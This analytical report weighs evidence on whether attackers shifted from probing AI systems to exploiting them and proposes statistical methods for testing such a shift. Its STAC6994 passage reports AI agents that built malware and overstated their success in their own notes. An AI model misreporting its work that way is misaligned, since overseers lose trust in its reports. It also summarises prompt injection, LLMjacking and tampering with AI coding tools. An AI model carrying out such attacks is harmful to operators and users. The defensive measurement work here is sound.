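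Check Point presents the breach as proof that AI now runs attacks. Sophos puts the same case at the lowest level of its autonomy scale, where a human uses AI to write something and then deploys it by hand. Neither description fits well, because the AI executed commands itself but the operator gave it a new prompt after about every five commands. If two experienced companies can classify one well-documented case so differently, a count of "AI-run attacks" will depend heavily on who counts them.

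### CrowdStrike's 89%

It is unclear what CrowdStrike's reported 89% increase for 2025 measures, though it looks like the strongest evidence of a trend. ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks* first describes it as a rise in AI-enabled attacks, and later as a rise in the use of AI among state-sponsored hackers. It could also mean a rise in attacks by adversaries that CrowdStrike classes as AI-enabled, and these three measures can differ a great deal.

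Suppose 100 groups each carry out 10 attacks a year, and a security company counts every attack by the 10 groups it knows use AI, whether or not the attack itself involved AI. Its count is 100. If the company learns that nine more groups use AI, the next year's count is 190, a rise of 90%, although there were 1,000 attacks in both years. The nine groups may have just started using AI, or they may have used it all along.

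A figure of this kind also becomes less informative as more attackers use AI. In September 2026, Hultquist said it was safe to assume that every attacker uses AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, the category "attacks by AI-using adversaries" includes all attacks.

The 89% does not measure attacks on AI systems under any of these readings. CrowdStrike's count of organisations with malicious prompts in their AI tools is much closer to the claim, but it covers only one year. CrowdStrike also said that hidden prompts meant to confuse AI systems that screen email had "not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

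### Why AI use is hard to prove

Attackers often use AI before an attack begins, so the victim finds no trace of it. In the STAC6994 case, about a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it against several companies' security products. The agents reported near-universal success in their notes, which the evidence didn't fully support. Sophos found no AI inside the malware, so a later victim who examined it would have seen an ordinary malicious program. Sophos learned of the agents only because the attacker had set up the development and testing environment inside a customer's network.

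Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. That seems right for cases with direct evidence, but companies also infer AI use from style, which can mislead them. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that criminals used AI to develop the exploit in its May report, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. The invented score is fairly persuasive, but tidy code with many comments is weaker evidence because some people write that way. PromptLock shows a different kind of error, since it did use AI but probably wasn't the work of criminals.

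An estimate of how many attacks involve AI could therefore be too low or too high, and its trend would also depend on how well investigators recognised AI-written code.

General statistics don't settle the matter either. According to Help Net Security, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may have helped attackers find some of these flaws, but the total covers all software and doesn't separate flaws that people found from flaws that models found.

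It still seems likely that most serious attackers use AI routinely in some way. Google says they most often use it as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting, and criminals who program probably find it as convenient as other programmers do. Adoption isn't universal, though. On the criminal forums that Sophos monitors, some members dismiss AI, and others worry that it will take their work.

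### Where using AI and attacking AI meet

Attackers who rely on AI need access to models, so they have a reason to attack AI accounts. In its September report, Google called the cost of advanced models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. Stealing access removes that barrier and makes the attacker's activity look like the victim's.

Several operations fit this pattern. Bissa Scanner's operator searched hacked servers for keys to at least eight AI providers and model hosts. Google found another exposed server whose owner managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run unauthorised work. Mandiant responded to several LLMjacking incidents in 2026, and Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges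 reached $1 million in the worst of them.

So more criminals using AI could well lead to more attacks on AI accounts, and these attacks would be purposeful, especially when the thieves resell the access. This is the best argument for treating the reports on AI use as support for PointGuard AI's claim. But its strength depends on how many attackers steal access instead of paying for it or running free models, and none of the reports measures this. The incidents show that criminals' use of AI leads to some attacks on AI accounts, but they don't show how fast these thefts are growing.

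The same reports also contain some direct evidence about attacks on AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed groups it tracked during 2025. In May 2026, it wrote that criminals such as TeamPCP had "begun targeting AI environments and software dependencies". In November, it reported that suspected North Korean hackers had tampered with Claude Code's settings to install a back door at cryptocurrency companies. Sophos also describes attacks on AI development tools as a distinct trend of 2026. One campaign used at least 19 imitation software packages to steal passwords and keys through developers' AI assistants.

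This sequence is closer to PointGuard AI's claim than any of the evidence about criminals using chatbots, but the evidence from the two years isn't directly comparable. The 2025 finding is about state-backed groups and attacks on the models themselves. The 2026 cases involve the software around the models, and TeamPCP isn't a state-backed group. Criminals may have been attacking that software in 2025 as well.

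In its one figure on attacks against models in use, Check Point reported in July that detections of longer malicious prompts, which are more typical of indirect prompt injection, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Measuring detections as a share of prompts adjusts for growing use, but a few customers testing their defences, or an improved detector, could produce a similar rise. The length of a prompt also doesn't show whether its author was a criminal.

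Mandiant's experience with clients suggests otherwise. It found that the most pressing problems are "rarely novel" attacks specific to AI, such as model theft, and are more often basic failures of security and oversight. One client's leaders worried that someone would steal their model or poison its training data, but their application used another company's model over the internet, so they had no model to steal or training data to poison. Mandiant gives a more ordinary example of the real risks, in which developers had stored chatbot conversations in users' browser histories.

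These findings come from Mandiant's assessments and tests, so they are evidence of clients' weaknesses, not of what attackers do. But those weaknesses give attackers little reason to develop special techniques for attacking AI systems. For example, an intruder who finds a company's chatbot conversations in a browser history can read them without knowing anything about language models.

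## Can counts reveal attackers' purpose, and how could a shift be tested?

If we set aside the few events that are neither, every total of attacks is a sum of two numbers:

total = probing + exploitation

Even a database that recorded every attack in the world would give only the total number of attacks. That total can double while the share of exploitation stays the same, or fall while that share rises. A longer series wouldn't help, because each new quarter adds another total without showing how it divides between probing and exploitation.

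So someone has to classify the events, and existing records rarely make that easy. The AI Incident Database has a field for an attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that such fields are optional and that people fill them in inconsistently. Most entries contain only basic information, such as a title, a date and a description.

### Why a share is easier to track than a total

A list that classifies its events still misses most attacks, and it probably misses probing more often than exploitation. This distorts the share, but it need not distort the change in the share. The relationship is simplest in odds, meaning exploitation divided by probing:

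recorded odds = true odds × (recording probability of exploitation ÷ recording probability of probing)

As an example, take a list that records 40% of exploitation and 5% of probing:

| | True exploitation | True probing | Recorded exploitation | Recorded probing | True odds | Recorded odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 100 | 900 | 40 | 45 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Second period | 200 | 800 | 80 | 40 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

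The recorded share is far too high in both periods (47% and 67%, against true shares of 10% and 20%), but the true odds and the recorded odds both rise by a factor of 2.25. The recorded odds would stay the same if better detection doubled both recording probabilities, or if companies deployed twice as many AI systems and attracted twice as many attacks of each kind. Researchers can therefore learn something about attackers' purpose from a classified list even when nobody knows how many attacks it misses.

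The comparison fails if recording changes for only one kind of event. If security companies stopped writing up scans because readers had lost interest, recorded probing would fall and exploitation's share of recorded events would rise, even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

### Turning markers into probabilities

Analysts still have to infer purpose from behaviour, using markers such as a tool written for the target's internals. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that inference:

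odds after seeing the marker = odds before × (chance of the marker under exploitation ÷ chance of the marker under probing)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst thinks that 20% of events are exploitation, which is odds of 1 to 4. The chances in this table are invented, but they reflect how easily researchers produce each marker:

| Marker | Chance under exploitation | Chance under probing | Likelihood ratio | Probability of exploitation afterwards |
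|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale of stolen access | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 94% |
| Tool written for the target's internals | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| Contact within a day of a flaw's disclosure | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |

Resale is nearly conclusive evidence of exploitation because researchers almost never do it. Speed is very weak evidence because researchers also work quickly. Most exploitation doesn't involve resale, so its absence lowers the probability of exploitation only from 20% to 15%.

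Analysts can't just multiply the ratios when several markers appear together. If tailored tools and speed were independent, the combined ratio would be 4 × 1.25 = 5, and the probability of exploitation would reach 56%. But a researcher who writes a tailored tool is probably trying to report a flaw before anyone else. If every such researcher acts within a day, 15% of probing has both markers, compared with 30% of exploitation. The combined ratio is then only 2, and the probability is 33%. In that case, seeing both markers is weaker evidence of exploitation than seeing a tailored tool without knowing the speed.

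The chances that probing and exploitation involve a tailored tool can also change over time. With the numbers in the table, 24% of all events involve one, half of them from exploitation and half from probing. If companies start paying rewards for finding flaws in AI tools, and the chance of a tailored tool under probing doubles to 30%, tailored tools will appear in 36% of events. An analyst who still assumed 15% would conclude that the share of exploitation had risen from 20% to 47%, when it hadn't changed. Anyone who tracks such markers therefore has to keep checking how often known researchers produce them.

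### How researchers recognised an earlier shift

Computer crime went through a similar change about twenty years before PointGuard AI's claim. *The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) dates the rise of online crime as a serious industry to "about 2004". Before then, much of the trouble came from amateurs who defaced websites and wrote malicious software to impress each other.

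Their evidence is mostly about how criminals organised their work. Some people collected bank passwords and sold them to brokers, who resold them to "cashiers", who emptied the accounts. Others ran networks of infected computers and rented them out. Specialist firms wrote malware, tested it against antivirus programs and supplied updates when it stopped working. Hobbyists don't need suppliers, price lists or money launderers.

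Attack counts were a poor guide even then. A British banking trade association reported that phishing attacks rose by 726% between 2005 and 2006, while losses rose by 44%. If both figures are right, the average loss per reported attack fell by more than 80%. Moore and colleagues also mention PhishTank, a group that collected reports of fake bank sites. Removing duplicates would have shrunk its total several-fold.

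*Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) provides the most detailed look at the market itself. From January to August 2006, the study logged public chat channels where criminals traded, collecting more than 13 million messages from over 100,000 nicknames. In a random sample of 3,789 lines, 5.4% offered hacked computers for sale and 1.9% asked to buy them. The channels also had a market for "confirmers", who posed as the owner of a stolen card when a money-transfer company called to check. Sellers advertised confirmers by gender, presumably so that the voice would match the name.

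Franklin and colleagues also estimated how much money was at stake. They found 87,143 distinct card numbers that passed a basic validity check and multiplied them by $427.50, the median loss in reported card fraud, to get about $37 million. Adding the bank balances that sellers had posted brought the total to $93 million. The total assumes that every card worked and that thieves emptied every account. It also includes $15.9 million of mortgage balances, which are usually debts that a thief couldn't have withdrawn.

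Herley and Florêncio argue in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* that these advertisements may reveal little about actual trade, because a busy channel is not evidence that much money changes hands. They cite an exchange in which accounts with a face value of $10 million were worth less than $500 to the traders. They attribute the low price to "rippers", who filled the channels, took payment and delivered nothing. Buyers couldn't tell honest thieves from dishonest ones, so they offered low prices, and anyone with valuable goods dealt privately with trusted partners.

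The chat logs support this objection. The channels had an automated service that supposedly looked up the credit limit of a stolen card. Franklin and colleagues read the code of one such program and found that it returned a made-up answer. They suspect that the channels' operators used the service to steal card numbers from other thieves, who submitted 25,696 different cards to it.

Herley and Florêncio's argument is a strong objection to the estimates of the market's size but a weaker one to the claim that motives shifted. Someone who cheats a card thief also wants money rather than recognition. Herley and Florêncio also believe that organised gangs made the serious profits outside the channels, which is closer to systematic exploitation than open trading would be. Actual sales are better evidence than advertisements, though they can be small. When researchers infiltrated a spam network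 and redirected some of its messages to a copy of the shop, 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88.

None of this evidence could have dated the change to a particular month. Franklin and colleagues observed a for-profit market in 2006, but they had no logs from the hobbyist years to compare it with. The date "about 2004" is a judgement that people who had watched the field published five years later, whereas PointGuard AI announced its shift within weeks.

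Prices might help track a similar change in AI. Franklin and colleagues point out that if demand for hacked computers stays constant and the price falls, the supply must have grown. For stolen model access, the discount from the official price would be a better measure than the price itself, because AI companies keep changing what they charge. If resellers offered 50% off one year and 80% off the next, thieves probably had more access to sell. But the discount would have to be calculated from completed purchases, because scammers with nothing to sell can advertise any price.

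### Fixing the rules before looking

A direct test would begin with a written case definition. This could follow Mengesha and colleagues' SORT format, which specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The question could be: "Among AI gateways and agent servers in a fixed panel, when outsiders make unauthorised contact, how many campaigns attempt theft, resale or damage per quarter?" Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a question is too narrow if many events match some parts of it but few match all.

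Researchers also need to choose the markers and the rule for combining them in advance. For example, the rule could classify an event as exploitation if it includes an attempt to take working credentials, sell access or run a cryptominer, and as "unclear" if its only markers are speed or a tailored tool. Lambros and Wilson also set their rule in advance when they compared four newer AI models with their existing classifier. They chose the score a model needed to win, and then reported that none had reached it. Without such a rule, it would have been tempting to choose whichever model gave the most interesting ranking.

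Two people should classify each event independently. The reviewer in Lambros and Wilson's project recorded a judgement before seeing the AI models' labels, so the labels could not bias it. A test for a shift must also hide each event's date from the people classifying it, because someone who believes that attackers changed in January 2026 may interpret the same log differently if it is dated December rather than February. Hiding the date requires some editing of the records, because CVE numbers contain a year and the name of a recent AI model reveals the approximate month.

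The percentage of events on which coders agree can overstate their reliability, because they will agree on some events by chance. If each classifies 15% of events as exploitation, they will agree on 74.5% of events by chance (0.15² + 0.85²). Agreement on 90% then gives a Cohen's kappa of only (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. The report of the test should give the result twice, once with the disputed events counted as exploitation and once with them counted as probing.

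The sensors must also keep the same decoy software, hosting companies and number of machines throughout. But a set of sensors that never changes becomes outdated, and attackers may learn to avoid it. Researchers can update the sensors by running the old and new ones side by side for one period and using the overlap to link the two series. Statisticians who track consumer prices usually use this method of linking when shops replace old products.

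A panel of decoys would still miss poisoned software updates and other attacks that reach victims without contacting an exposed server. Covering those attacks requires a fixed group of companies that agree to share their logs, including uneventful ones. Researchers should date each event by when it happened and count all requests from one campaign as a single event.

### A model for the counts

Analysts often use a negative binomial model for counts like these. One version for monthly data is:

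Yₜ ~ NegBin(μₜ, k)

log μₜ = log Eₜ + log Fₜ + α + βt + γSₜ

The symbols mean the following:

- t is the number of the month.
- Yₜ is the number of exploitation campaigns recorded for that month so far.
- μₜ is the number the model expects.
- k describes how irregular the counts are. Their variance is μₜ + μₜ²/k, so a small k means large swings.
- Eₜ is exposure, such as the number of AI servers that outsiders can reach.
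- Fₜ is the fraction of that month's events that people have reported by the day of the analysis.
- α sets the starting level.
- β is the steady monthly growth in the rate.
- Sₜ is 0 before January 2026 and 1 from then on.
- γ is the size of the step. The rate is multiplied by e^γ, so γ = 0.69 means that it doubled.

A simpler Poisson model assumes that the variance equals the mean, so with 20 expected events the standard deviation is about 4.5. In the negative binomial model with k = 5, the standard deviation is 10, and a month with 35 events is no longer very surprising. The wider spread matters because a single publicised flaw can set off several campaigns at once.

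The term log Eₜ is an offset, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1, so if exposure doubles and nothing else changes, the expected count doubles too. An index of exposure is sufficient, because α absorbs any constant scale. Trout and colleagues build one by dividing each measure of AI usage by its 2023 value and averaging the results. They use it only to ask whether incidents and usage are growing at similar speeds, because they think the available data can't give an absolute rate.

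The analyst would fit the model twice, once to exploitation and once to probing. PointGuard AI's claim requires γ to be larger for exploitation than for probing. If both kinds of attack have the same exposure, Eₜ cancels in that comparison, so the test of purpose doesn't depend on a good measure of deployment. The separate fits are still useful because exploitation's share can rise simply because probing declines, even if operators face no more exploitation than before.

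#### Late reports

Dividing the count by Fₜ, the expected share of events already public, corrects for late reports. If past experience suggests that 40% of events become public within a month, and the latest month has 12 so far, the estimate is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. The correction also raises the standard deviation from about 3.5 to about 9.

Exploitation and probing need separate values of Fₜ. Suppose 80% of exploitation but only 50% of probing becomes public within three months. If exploitation's true share of incidents were 15%, it would look like 22% in the newest quarter, and every new quarter would seem to show the start of a shift. Sensor logs mostly avoid this problem because they record each contact immediately.

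#### Choosing the date

An analyst who chooses January 2026 before looking at the data can test whether γ is zero. Searching for the best date makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

A proper change-point test accounts for the search for the best date. A computer generates thousands of artificial series from the model without a step, finds the date in each where a step fits best, and records the size of that chance step. The step in the real data is significant only if it is larger than 95% of the chance steps. The growth term β has to stay in the model throughout, because otherwise a gradual rise over two years will look like a step somewhere in the middle.

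#### Classification errors

If software does the classifying, the analyst also has to correct for its errors:

estimated true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the fraction of labels that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real cases that the software finds. If it labels 100 events as exploitation, with 80% precision and 50% recall, the estimate is 160. Lambros and Wilson make this kind of correction for each category of risk within a negative binomial model. They also let precision and recall vary over their plausible ranges, so that the uncertainty carries through to the final ranking. (They write that low precision leads to a large upward correction, but on its own it lowers the estimate. Only missed cases raise it.)

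The correction's accuracy depends on the quality of the hand-checked sample. For 16 of their 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall among the records from the harm database, so they assumed about 1%, which alone would multiply a count by about 100. No correction can recover a category that the software never uses. One of their classifiers never labelled a record as outside the list of risks, although about 38% of the hand-checked records fell outside it.

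Precision also changes when the mix of events changes. Suppose the software recognises 80% of exploitation and wrongly labels 10% of probing as exploitation. Its precision is 59% if exploitation makes up 15% of events and 77% if the share is 30%. Using the first period's precision for the second would hide part of a real shift. It is safer to re-estimate both error rates from a hand-checked sample of each period.

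### How many events would be enough?

The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of events needed in each period:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of exploitation before and after, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no change, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a change that is real (the test's power). For a rise from 15% to 30%, the formula gives (1.157 + 0.489)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 120 events per period. Smaller changes need far more:

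| Share of exploitation | Events needed per period |
|---|---|
| 15% to 20% | about 910 |
| 15% to 25% | about 250 |
| 15% to 30% | about 120 |
| 15% to 45% | about 36 |

PointGuard AI's tracker had only 27 entries from July to September 2026. With 27 events in each of two quarters, the test would detect a doubling of the share from 15% to 30% only about a quarter of the time. The share would have to rise to about 50% for the test to have 80% power. Only an observed rise of about 22 points or more would be statistically significant, so if the true rise were 15 points, any significant rise would overstate it by roughly half or more.

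Even 120 is a best-case figure, because the formula assumes that the events are independent and the labels are correct. If each campaign produces three entries on average, 120 campaigns require about 360 entries. If the software mislabels events at the rates in the previous example, a rise from 15% to 30% would look like a rise from 20.5% to 31%, and detecting it would require about 270 campaigns.

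Decoys record many more events, but few of them are exploitation. On the University of Luxembourg's server, 3 of the 2,342 visiting addresses tried to steal credentials. Detecting a doubling of that share would take about 18,000 addresses per period, or more than a year of data from one such server. Adding servers would speed this up, but less than proportionally, because the same scanners visit many of them.

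### Which results would count?

Anyone running the test should decide in advance how to interpret each possible outcome. These three examples show why a lack of statistical significance isn't the same as evidence against a shift:

| Exploitation before | Exploitation after | Change in share (95% interval) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 120 | 36 of 120 | +15 points (+5 to +25) | Evidence for a rise |
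| 18 of 120 | 24 of 120 | +5 points (−5 to +15) | Neither, since no change and a doubling both fit |
| 90 of 600 | 93 of 600 | +0.5 points (−4 to +5) | Evidence against a rise of more than 5 points |

A rise in the share supports PointGuard AI's claim about the direction of the shift. Support for the claimed date also requires the model with a step in January 2026 to fit better than one with steady growth.

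The finding should also appear in at least two sets of sensors with different owners, and should still hold when any one large campaign is removed from the data. If it depends on markers that researchers often produce, or begins in the month when the operator installed a new decoy, it is not evidence for or against a shift. Neither is a rise in the total number of attacks, however steep.

A test of the January date would depend on old logs, because new sensors can't record what happened in 2025. Some operators ran decoys in both late 2025 and 2026. If they kept the raw records and didn't change the machines, two coders could still classify a random sample of those records without knowing the dates. Future changes would be easier to test well.

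### What legal reporting duties could supply

Governments can require companies to report incidents that would otherwise stay secret. This is how Mengesha and colleagues describe the rules for AI as of May 2026:

| Rule | Who has to report | What they report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to combine the reports or share them publicly |
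| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | No duty to combine the reports or share them publicly |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure requirement |

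The EU rules cover the most companies, but most of the rules will not apply for some time. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a new law delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

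The American thresholds exclude most of the cases that security companies write about. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The theft from the Grok-linked wallet was worth less than $200,000. The Mercor breach was much more serious, but Mercor is a data vendor rather than a frontier developer.

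Rules for critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, cover a wider range of victims. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to issue that rule. The act protects individual reports from public release, although CISA is supposed to publish anonymised summaries. The act isn't specific to AI, so a company could report a stolen login without mentioning the coding agent it came from.

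A register of serious incidents couldn't show whether attackers had shifted from probing to exploitation, because companies report breaches and harm but not minor probing of their chatbots. Almost every hostile event in the register would be exploitation, whatever attackers in general were doing. The register could still provide a more reliable count of serious exploitation than news reports do, because it would use a fixed definition and record when incidents occurred. The first year's figures would need careful handling, since the number of known incidents will jump when the reporting duty begins.

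In 2002, California passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data is stolen, and at least 34 other states had followed by 2009. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare them, and they found that identity theft fell slightly after the laws took effect. Moore and colleagues proposed minimum standards for the notices, which some companies had hidden in marketing material, and a central clearing house to help researchers, regulators and the press find every reported breach. Reporting rules can also keep incidents out of the record. When the British government told fraud victims to report to their bank instead of the police, recorded fraud fell almost to zero.

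Trout and colleagues, whose report comes largely from the insurance industry, recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. The database could be more useful than mandatory disclosure for studying attackers' purpose, because companies could describe failed attempts without embarrassing themselves. But its data would depend on which companies chose to take part, and a change in participants could be mistaken for a change in attackers.

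Data on financial losses may be easier to collect than descriptions of incidents. Moore and colleagues praise the Banque de France and the British banks' association for publishing national totals of what banks lose to phishing and other fraud. Banks already record these losses for their own accounts, and AI providers and cloud companies presumably also record the charges they refund or write off after someone uses a stolen key. Monthly totals from a fixed group of these companies would measure what thieves took, though they would miss espionage and include some ordinary billing disputes.
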